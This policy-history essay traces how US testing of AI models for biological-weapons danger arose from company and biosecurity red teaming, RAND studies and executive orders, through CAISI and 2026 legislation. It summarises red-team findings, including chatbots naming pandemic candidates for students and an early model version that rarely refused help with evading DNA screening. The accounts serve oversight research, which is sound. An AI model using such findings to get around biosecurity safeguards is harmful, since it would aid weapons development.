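Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, began working with AI developers in February 2023, after Anthropic approached it. Gryphon's executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, described the work in his *Written Statement* (2023) to a Senate forum on AI. His biologists wrote several dozen questions about what the maker of a biological weapon would need to know. They asked each question at least ten times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes, but they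 answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time.

Gryphon then ran more than a dozen of its questions 10,000 times on versions that simulated the model as it was several months or a year earlier. The simulated older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, because the models did not yet understand scientific concepts. If that is right, the AI commission would have learned almost nothing by testing language models in 2021.

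Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports more than 150 hours of testing over six months. Anthropic thought a model without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster than with the internet alone. It described the effect as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and expected a serious risk within two to three years. It also changed how it trained its models and added filters to the public product.

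In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive explained to senators why the company had started with biology. He said that bias and false information were already present, and that large-scale misuse of AI, above all in biology, might be two or three years away. The danger that AI systems acting on their own could threaten humanity as a whole was further off. He found this last risk too abstract to make policy about directly, and thought it best to work first on nearer risks that "serve as practice". Anthropic likewise called its biology work a test project, and expected the method to be useful later for risks such as deception by AI systems.

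This is the best evidence that model testing for biological danger came out of the safety community. Anthropic, which worried about losing control of AI, chose biology partly as a rehearsal. It also took biology seriously as a danger in itself. Amodei told the senators that he most wanted their attention on the medium-term risks, which he called "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security", and he plainly meant it. Anthropic presented national security as an area that governments already knew well and in which they could easily work with companies. By the summer of 2023, then, the safety community was describing the risks in terms of defense because that was a good way to get governments to listen.

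The experiment that got the most attention was also the weakest. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a class at MIT in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how someone might obtain them, mostly without objecting. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified them, but acknowledged that chatbots at the time could not reliably guide a beginner through the whole process.

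The class had no comparison group, and the researchers described it as "a qualitative classroom exercise". The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. So the exercise cannot show whether the chatbots helped more than an hour with a search engine would have. Sandbrink, writing in the same month, considered that an open question. The paper recommended wider screening of DNA orders. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the exercise, was affiliated with SecureBio and with the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on such screening. The paper also recommended that outside specialists evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public gets access to it. Ten months later, the four biosecurity groups asked the biotechnology commission for something similar.

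### How the tests reached Washington

Government officials seem to have learned about the danger mostly from the people running the tests. Amodei wrote in July 2023 that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials, who found the results "disquieting". Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt used ChatGPT in 2023 to plan a dangerous pathogen, put the unassembled ingredients into test tubes, and had a colleague take them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks. The colleague was evidently Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, since Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him carrying such a box into a briefing there.

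The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden administration on July 21, 2023. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, and to pay significant attention to several dangers, starting with biological, chemical and radiological risks. These included ways a system could "lower barriers to entry" for making weapons. The promise covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market, and there was no penalty for breaking it. Anthropic wrote that it had advocated for the commitments as well as joining them.

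Four days later Amodei asked the Senate to go further. He proposed that new models be required to pass safety tests before release, with priority for biology and other national security risks, and suggested that NIST oversee the system. He accepted that strict standards might substantially slow AI development. This was his second proposal. His first was to secure the supply of chips and protect trained models from theft, which he presented as ways to keep the American lead.

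RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, meanwhile ran an experiment with Gryphon's help. Teams with similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and others with only the internet. In December 2023 Casagrande reported that the teams with a model had planned the operational side significantly better, though not the science, and warned that there were few teams. The final report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), appeared the next month, and RAND summarized the result as no measurable change in the risk of an attack. OpenAI's uplift study of GPT-4 followed within days.

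President Biden issued his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, before these results were out. It required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and to report the results of their safety tests, including whether a model could make it easier for people outside governments to obtain biological weapons. The order applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, and the threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In principle, it therefore covered the largest design tools as well as chatbots. It did not require companies to pass any test, and a bad result could not by itself stop a release.

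The order also required the Pentagon to commission a study of AI and biology from the National Academies, which published it in 2025, and the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might be misused to make weapons. Homeland Security delivered its assessment to the White House in April 2024 and published it in June. According to Axios' *DHS: AI holds promises, risks for biosecurity* (2024), the department found that AI lowered the barrier to designing new molecules, which raised the risk of chemical and biological attacks, but that many current models had high failure rates. It wanted government, industry and universities to keep talking to each other, and it saw uses for AI in tracing an attack to its source.

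Days after the order, the administration announced the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models. That November it published its first pre-release test of a commercial model, which it carried out with its British counterpart and which covered biology among other subjects. A National Security Memorandum of October 24, 2024 made the institute the government's main contact for such tests and directed it to try to test at least two leading models within 180 days, including for their ability to speed up the development of biological and chemical weapons. Testing remained voluntary for the companies.

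Model testing had thus become a national security program about two years after OpenAI recruited its first experts. In August 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assessed the danger in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*. For what chatbots could do, it relied on four studies, by OpenAI, RAND, Anthropic and the class at MIT. None came from a government agency or from either commission.

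### Could biodefense officials have started it?

There is a case that traditional biodefense officials began the testing, though hardly anyone seems to have argued it in print. Much of the expertise came from their field. Casagrande had inspected weapons programs for the United Nations, and the arms-control specialists who tested GPT-4 had learned their trade from governments and treaties. The officials had also worried about terrorists for decades. Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official, told senators in September 2023 that the classified record contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which people outside governments had tried to use biological weapons on a large scale. Even without a theory of superintelligence, an official who had read those files could have wondered how a chatbot might help such people.

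In an earlier case, a defense institution raised the question first. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) mentions scientists who used AI to generate thousands of potentially lethal chemicals. They worked for a small American drug company and published their result in March 2022. They tried the experiment because a Swiss government laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited them to speak about misuse. The AI was a chemical design tool, not a language model, and the experiment did not lead to regular testing. But it shows that traditional defense institutions could think of the problem without help from the safety community.

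The American evidence is weaker. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by the end of Biden's term the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, so there were officials who could have taken an interest. The nearest public sign of their own initiative is *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and Tsang, 2024), which MITRE, a nonprofit research contractor, wrote for the biosecurity center of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It dates from October 2024, though secret work could have begun much earlier without outsiders knowing.

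Several specialists in biological weapons were also unconvinced. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programs, told Semafor that weapons work depends on hands-on knowledge that an AI model cannot reproduce. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins center pointed out that nobody can reliably predict how a new pathogen will behave in a population. Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers who wrote about the danger rarely addressed such arguments. If specialists like these had made the decision in early 2023, they might well have thought the tests premature. Others changed their minds after seeing what the models could do, including Casagrande, who wrote that he was "surprised and dismayed".

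Alstott is an awkward witness for the biodefense side, because by the time he testified he worked for RAND, and the press described him as a prominent effective altruist, part of a movement strongly interested in AI catastrophe. Like several of the most important people involved, he had both backgrounds.

### What the commissions gave the testers

The early testing shows little sign of the commissions' influence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Casagrande did not mention either commission in their accounts of the weapons tests, and the July 2023 commitments don't mention them either. Amodei's testimony includes one idea associated with the AI commission, the National AI Research Resource, which he wanted to use to fund research on measuring what AI models can do.

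Amodei did cite a former AI commissioner, noting that Jason Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony on March 8, 2023. Matheny is the most important link between the commissions and model testing. He served in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He then went to RAND, which ran one of the early studies and helped with the executive order.

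Presidents seldom cite the reports behind their orders, so how an order was drafted is better evidence of a commission's influence than whether the order names it. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding an explanation of RAND's part. Citing Politico's reporting, he wrote that RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contained the rules on testing and reporting. He added that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to Congress the month before it was issued. Cruz's letter is partisan, much of it is about censorship, and he had an interest in making RAND's role look large. RAND agrees that it contributed, but it described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions and told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

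Matheny, a former AI commissioner, therefore ran the institute that helped draft the federal government's first rules on reporting model tests. The commission does not deserve credit for this, because its final report contained nothing like those rules and Matheny had already worked on the subject before he joined it, including as head of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office. The commission may have helped his standing with people in both parties, but RAND's work on AI and biology had other backing. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 article in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, both to spend as Matheny chose. In September 2023 he also joined the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. RAND said that funders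 could not influence its findings and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

Eric Schmidt, who sat on both commissions, is a less useful link. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, a critic interviewed by Politico, thought Open Philanthropy was copying the way Schmidt had built influence in Washington by paying for people in useful positions. But no public evidence connects Schmidt with the first tests.

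### What the biotechnology commission borrowed

Influence in the other direction is much easier to trace, because the staff of the biotechnology commission listed their sources in the January 2024 paper on risk. The paper's central table came from Stephanie Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer published by CSET, the Georgetown policy center that Matheny had founded. Another main source, a Foreign Policy article cited as evidence that chatbots add nothing to what is already on the internet, was almost certainly also by Batalis, since CSET noted at the time that she had written for the magazine on chatbots and biological weapons.

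| Source in the staff paper | What the staff used it for | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Batalis's explainer | The risk table | CSET, almost entirely funded by Open Philanthropy |
| The Foreign Policy article | Chatbots offer nothing that the internet does not | Its apparent author worked at CSET |
| RAND's red-team study | The same point | Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in spring 2023; whether any of it paid for this study is unclear |
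| NTI's report on AI and the life sciences | Harmful findings are already in published papers | Unclear; Open Philanthropy has funded NTI's biosecurity work |
| Helena, a nonprofit | Few studies measure the actual risk | Unclear |
| Statement by Alexander Titus, a commissioner, for Senator Schumer's AI forums | Government or industry could set up a systematic way to assess models | None known |
| A drug company's press release | Chatbots may soon operate design tools | The company |

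CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Critics cited by Politico thought such money was steering Washington toward speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. They also suspected that the policies it favored, especially licenses for advanced AI, would protect the leading companies. The commission's staff paper is a poor example of this. Open Philanthropy funded much of its evidence, yet the staff came to believe that chatbots did not significantly increase the danger. RAND had found no measurable effect, and Batalis warned in her explainer that concentrating on AI alone could distract from older gaps in biosecurity. This fits Open Philanthropy's reply to Politico that many of those it funds do not share its concerns about AI catastrophe.

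There was also a connection through staff. Politico reported in October 2023 that Senator Young's office had a biosecurity fellow paid by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped to create. Young's spokesperson told Politico that the fellow had little to do with AI policy and was working mostly on Young's role as a member of the biotechnology commission. Horizon said it did not pursue policy goals through its fellows or assign them to particular offices. The staff papers came out three months later, but it isn't known whether the fellow worked on them. The commission's final report left the tests out, so if Horizon had wanted to get AI testing onto the commission's agenda, it failed.

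The commission's staff cited Titus, one of its own commissioners, when they suggested systematic assessments, which is the best evidence that some of the interest in testing came from within the commission. But Amodei had proposed a testing regime under NIST six months before the staff offered the option of an independent group under the same agency. By the time they did, the AI Safety Institute already existed at NIST, so the staff were suggesting a smaller version of something the administration had begun to build.

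The AI commission developed its interest in biology largely on its own, and Matheny's presence did not turn it toward testing. The biotechnology commission also came to its interest in AI as a tool for discovery on its own, from its mandate and from what companies were doing. It mostly borrowed its analysis of how a private person might misuse a chatbot from CSET and RAND, which had drawn on a debate started by AI companies and a few biosecurity specialists. That may be why the commissioners dropped the independent group from the final report but kept the proposals they could defend on their own grounds.

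## Did national security sustain the tests after Washington turned away from "safety" in 2025?

The federal government kept testing AI models for biological danger after the administration changed in 2025, but it gave up its only means of making companies report their own results, and it has published little about its findings. On January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI safety, which contained the reporting rule. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the first director of the AI Safety Institute left her post. The administration did not close the institute, though it could easily have done so.

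### The institute's new brief

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST (2025), the center remains inside NIST and is industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation saw mostly continuity. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for the group that the institute's "core mission" would continue under a new name, and credited support from both parties.

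MacKenzie was closer to the truth about biology. The center now has a third name, because Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". (*We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects at NASA.) But the center's mandate, as listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still covers biological testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

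The word "demonstrable" favors dangers that have already been measured, and by 2025 companies and biosecurity groups had been measuring biological danger for more than two years. The examples do not include the danger that AI systems might escape human control, which is the greatest worry for much of the safety community. The mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" by AI systems only in connection with adversaries' products. Federal policy thus kept biology but not problems such as deception by AI, which Anthropic had taken up biology partly to practice for.

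Biosecurity appears in one of the center's six duties. Two others concern rivals' AI systems and the state of international competition, and another is to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed the arrangement. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the plan calls for CAISI to lead evaluations of the most advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that understand biological risks. The plan's biosecurity section calls for CAISI and the security agencies to keep these evaluations up to date, and for a rule requiring institutions with federal research money to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders.

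According to the Johns Hopkins guide, the provision on evaluations resembles one in the National Security Memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. Model testing was therefore already framed as a defense matter when Trump took office, so although his officials had to drop the word "safety", they did not need a new reason for the tests.

### More agreements, fewer public results

CAISI has since increased the number of participating developers from the institute's two to five, without compelling any of them. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* reported. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 remain in force, though Politico reported that the parties had renegotiated them to fit the new administration's directives.

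*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The administration did not disclose the terms of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result. An interagency task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) evaluates the models under CAISI's supervision. CAISI also inherited this task force from the AI Safety Institute, which had set it up in November 2024.

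However, the models named in the center's summaries that NIST lists have all been Chinese since mid-2025: several from DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and two from Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The summaries do not mention biological tests, but the institute's first published test of an American model, in November 2024, covered biology.

Rivalry with China is an obvious explanation, since CAISI's mandate includes assessing adversaries' systems. Access probably matters too. These Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI can download them and report what it likes, whereas an American company that hands over an unreleased model will want confidentiality. The government now tells the public more about Chinese models than about the American ones most Americans use. If CAISI is not testing the Chinese models for biological danger, it is neglecting open-weight models,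 whose safeguards are the easiest to remove.

Some work on biology has continued. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a briefing for CAISI staff working on standards related to biology. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that testers from CAISI and its British counterpart had attacked the company's filters for blocking help with dangerous weapons, and that it had strengthened the filters as a result.

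DualChem, the first benchmark from CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, is about chemistry. Scale signed the agreement in February 2025 and published the benchmark in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the idea came from Scale's dealings with the original AI Safety Institute, and the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. DualChem has 600 questions that someone could ask for good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it, and they were right about half the time; the best scored about 67 percent.

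The refusals surprised the researchers more. They expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. But the benchmark still measures written answers, which the Active Site trial showed may reveal little about what a novice can do in a laboratory.

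NIST has begun to address that gap. In November 2026 it published a draft guide to uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and asked for comments by February 22, 2027. Companies, RAND and biosecurity groups had been running such studies since 2023, so the government is standardizing a method that others worked out.

### Ten million dollars

For fiscal 2026 Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million, the same sum the AI commission had for its original term. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously on June 25, 2026, for a bill to put the center into permanent law. The bill, by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

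Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the center's many responsibilities. He proposed $100 million a year and an end to the cap on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but worried about the bill's chances. Outside groups also called for funding. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* urged Congress to fund NIST and CAISI's work on AI and biosecurity, which it called unique and urgent.

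An authorization only permits later spending, and the committee's vote did not make the bill law. But a unanimous vote is good evidence that the center no longer depends on one administration's goodwill. At the same meeting the committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to put the National AI Research Resource into law, an idea the AI commission had championed. None of the commission's other proposals came closer to model testing in 2026, though the two bills have little in common apart from their sponsor.

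### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, three weeks before the committee's vote, Trump signed an order on the most advanced AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns hacking and does not mention biology.

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber attacks. The director of the NSA decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and under one clause the section does not authorize a mandatory license or approval. A month earlier, according to the DeepLearning.AI article,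 the White House was considering an order that would have required approval before release.

The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. The order would not cover a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking. In practice the strongest models tend to be good at both, and a company that has already lent its model to the NSA may be willing to lend it to CAISI's biologists, though the order does nothing to make that happen.

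It does show what a testing program designed by security agencies looks like: classified, voluntary, and focused first on the government's own computers and the country's critical infrastructure. Two of its five sections deal mainly with defending systems or prosecuting hackers.

### OpenAI's bills on biological weapons

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules covering testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory pre-release evaluations (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). Days later the company endorsed several bills that it argued would help keep AI from speeding up the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026) names three of them, plus one provision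 of a fourth, the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | What it would do | Link to the biotechnology commission | Developers must have models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Biological Data Act | The Energy Department would build a single entry point to biological data | Two commissioners, Young and Padilla, are sponsors | No |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | NIST would set standards that make biological data usable by AI models | Follows the commission's call for data standards | No |
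| SCALE Biology Act | A federal program on the science of measurement in engineering biology | Its two lead sponsors are not commissioners | No |
| FRONTIER Act, one provision | Leading AI companies would have to use independent evaluators | None known | Yes |

The first three bills hardly look like measures against biological weapons. NSCEB's press release on the first, *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), presents it as a way for America to keep its lead. The commission's fact sheet on the second, *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026), presents the combination of AI and biotechnology as a source of innovation. Bergeson and Hutton's *Bipartisan Bill Intends to Advance U.S. Leadership in Biotechnology* (2026) describes the third in similar terms. Better data and measurement could help scientists build defenses, which may be what OpenAI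 had in mind. They would also help OpenAI, which sells its models to biologists.

Only the FRONTIER Act provision deals with model testing, and it would require OpenAI's competitors to adopt a practice that OpenAI already follows. This gives OpenAI a commercial reason to support it, though not a discreditable one. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported the endorsement as support for mandatory outside reviews, which is close to what the four biosecurity groups asked the biotechnology commission for in April 2024.

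### The commission's part

The biotechnology commission (NSCEB) had almost no visible part in keeping the tests going. According to its July 2026 newsletter, 26 provisions that reflect its recommendations had become law, and White House executive actions had included nine of its recommendations. The newsletter does not list the nine, but model testing cannot be among them because the commission's final report did not propose it. The rest of the newsletter covers biological data, the defense bills, China's progress and a tour of the states.

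One commissioner, Todd Young, supported the testers in his work as a senator. In April 2024 he, Maria Cantwell and two other senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have put the AI Safety Institute into law and given model testing a permanent federal home. The bill did not pass. A year later, the commission Young chaired published a report that barely mentioned the institute. His support for both the bill and the report suggests that he did not think testing unimportant, and perhaps that he saw it as a matter for the Commerce Department and another committee.

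Congress was still hearing about the biological abilities of AI models from the same circle of people. In December 2025 Pannu (2025), who co-wrote the four groups' letter, told a House subcommittee that leading models were close to the top score on the knowledge questions in one computational biology benchmark. Pannu said the models still struggled with the parts that require carrying out a task or combining results.

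### The position in November 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for legislators updated on November 16, reports that Congress has passed no law giving any agency broad authority over AI, including its use in biology. The briefing mentions neither CAISI nor the biotechnology commission.

The firm federal rules apply to laboratories and materials. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy against high-risk life sciences research. It covers work that creates or alters a dangerous organism from a computer design, but it does not cover purely computational research, including building software that could design new agents, unless a country of concern or similar entity is involved. The November policy on DNA orders places duties on suppliers and their customers but, in the service's reading, not necessarily on AI model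 developers.

Several bills would go a little further. S. 3952 would have NIST produce standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes measures against AI's unintended use for chemical, biological and radiological threats. The *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), from Senators Tim Kaine and Ted Budd, would require an analysis of the risks of engineering biology. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devote an appendix of about 15 pages to legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

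In the meantime, the companies decide how to test their own models. The research service describes a framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 for assessing its models, and a reward of up to $50,000 for anyone who finds a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to an agency.

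A recent test shows the voluntary system at its best. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before the model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes trials of several versions, some with safeguards removed. The model was highly capable in biology but showed no clear jump over its predecessors. One early version, which ran without the separate filters that surround the model, rarely refused requests related to evading DNA screening, while the versions with full public safeguards refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

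SecureBio is a nonprofit, and its report doesn't describe any government agency taking part in the exchange. OpenAI could have released the first version anyway. The outcome depended on the company's willingness to let outsiders look and to act on what they found.

### What the survival of the tests proves

The best evidence that national security protected the tests is how the administration treated subjects without that protection. In the AI Action Plan, it directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's framework for managing AI risks, but gave biological testing its own section. All of these subjects had been part of the broad federal agenda on AI under Biden, and the one that officials could describe as a matter of defense survived. Without that justification, biological testing might well have been dropped too.

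Other factors helped sustain the tests. AI companies wanted a government partner, if only because a federal test reassures customers and may forestall stricter rules. Legislators from both parties liked the institute, and it cost little. These factors are compatible with the defense framing, and some depend on it, since Republicans who disliked talk of safety found it easier to vote for a center with "security" in its proposed name.

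But keeping a program going is much easier than starting one. By January 2025 the institute had staff, agreements with two leading developers, a task force and a published method. OpenAI and Anthropic had been testing their models for biological danger since 2022 and 2023, and would have continued without any federal center. Lutnick's department only had to decide not to close the institute. People from AI companies, the safety community and biosecurity organizations had already noticed that a chatbot might help a novice do biological harm, worked out how to measure that, and persuaded companies to hand over unreleased models.

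The June 2026 order is a fairer test of what security agencies start on their own, and it came after a developer's warning. In April, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. According to the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, the White House hastily assembled a task force only after that, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank heads to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, the federal agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

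## Would the defense framing have led to model testing by itself?

In 2026, security agencies began a testing program for AI hacking only after a company had warned them about its own model. Biology might have gone the same way if the people working on catastrophic risk from AI, including safety staff inside AI companies, had chosen other careers, while the two commissions, the Pentagon, the weapons laboratories and the biosecurity organizations carried on as before. Some regular testing of chatbots for biological danger would probably still have begun by the end of 2026. But it would have started two or three years later than it did, and the commissions are unlikely to have been the cause.

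### Five steps to a test

A government needs five things before it tests chatbots for biological danger. Officials must see a general-purpose model as a possible source of the danger and believe they can measure that danger. They also need a method, access to the companies' models, and an agency with orders to do the testing.

| Step | AI commission | Biotechnology commission | Who supplied what was missing |
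|---|---|---|---|
| See a general-purpose model as the danger | No; it feared a rival state with genetic data | Staff considered chatbots and found no significant risk | AI companies, CSET, RAND |
| Believe the danger is measurable | Only the reliability of the government's own systems | Staff thought so, but knew of few studies | RAND; also Alexander Titus, a commissioner |
| Have a method | Red teams to protect government AI | Staff wanted "risk assessments" and did not describe them | OpenAI, Anthropic, Gryphon Scientific |
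| Gain access to models | Only to software the government buys | No proposal | Companies, through voluntary agreements |
| Give an agency the task | NIST, for metrics of trustworthiness | Staff suggested NIST; the final report named nobody | Amodei's proposal of July 2023, then the AI Safety Institute |

The AI commission did not get past the first step. The biotechnology commission's staff took the first two steps with outside help and had an answer to the fifth, but they left the method vague and ignored the problem of access.

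Each step depends on the earlier ones, so even moderate doubt about each makes completing all five unlikely. If a commission working alone had a 60 percent chance of taking each step once it had taken the previous one, it would have about an 8 percent chance of completing all five. At 80 percent a step, the chance would be about 33 percent. The biosecurity organizations would still have been available to advise the commission, but much of what they told it in 2024 came from the companies' own red teaming.

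### The case that defense officials would have got there

The best evidence from the commissions that the defense framing could have led to model testing by itself is the staff's January 2024 option for an independent group under NIST to assess the risks of models. The same two-page paper included an idea much like the AI sandbox that Congress wrote into the defense act for fiscal 2025. If one idea from that paper could become law within a year, another might have. Without the safety community, NIST would have had no AI Safety Institute, so the proposed group would have looked less like a duplicate and more necessary.

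Outside the commissions, testing is common in the defense world. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, has AI "testbeds" at seven national laboratories, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. Staff use these experimental computing systems, some of which can hold classified data, to red-team AI models for several dangers, including weapons of mass destruction.

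One senior scientist at these laboratories, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, had taken several of the five steps by September 2023. He told a Senate committee that a small group "working in secret with sufficiently powerful AI tools" could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. In his written statement, *Testimony of Rick Stevens* (2023), he proposed that the department, as a neutral party, develop ways to assess the risks of other organizations' models. Over the previous four years he had helped organize seven meetings on AI, with more than 1,300 scientists and engineers, so his interest in the subject predated ChatGPT.

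Stevens's warning is still only a short passage in a statement that mostly called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so that America would have the best AI for science and security before anyone else. He also spoke six weeks after Amodei had told another Senate committee about AI and biological weapons, so it is hard to know how much of his concern about biology was independent.

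### Who started the nuclear tests?

The strongest precedent for a defense-led program is the testing of AI models for nuclear danger. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal for the Energy Department, was already involved in September 2023, before President Biden's order on AI. At the hearing where Stevens spoke, the department's deputy secretary, David Turk, said that NNSA laboratories were studying how AI could improve an adversary's understanding of nuclear devices. According to *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (2023), NNSA was also working with industry "to analyze AI model outputs" and develop safeguards. Turk argued that companies could not do this alone because much of the threat information belongs to the intelligence agencies.

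NNSA did not necessarily have the idea first. OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4 had included a specialist in verifying nuclear warheads, and in July 2023 seven companies had promised the White House that they would look for radiological risks in their models. Turk cited those promises. The work may also have been at an early stage. Three months later, Fu (2023), in *Testimony of Helena Fu*, described the department's work in nearly the same sentence, but by then the analysis was only meant to "inform potential future development" of protections.

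The Biden order of October 2023 made the work a formal duty and widened it, directing the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether AI output could pose nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. In May 2024, Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) described NNSA's red teaming as part of that order.

In April 2024, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to work with NNSA and the national laboratories on such evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings, and neither it nor the NNSA official whom Axios quoted explained who had approached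 whom.

Most likely, the weapons laboratories began asking on their own how AI might help a nuclear adversary, since that is their job, and the safety community supplied the first leading model they could test from the inside. Without Anthropic, the laboratories would have needed another willing company, and they might well have found one. Axios noted that AI companies were competing for government contracts, and a company that wants to sell to the Energy Department has a good reason to let the department examine its product.

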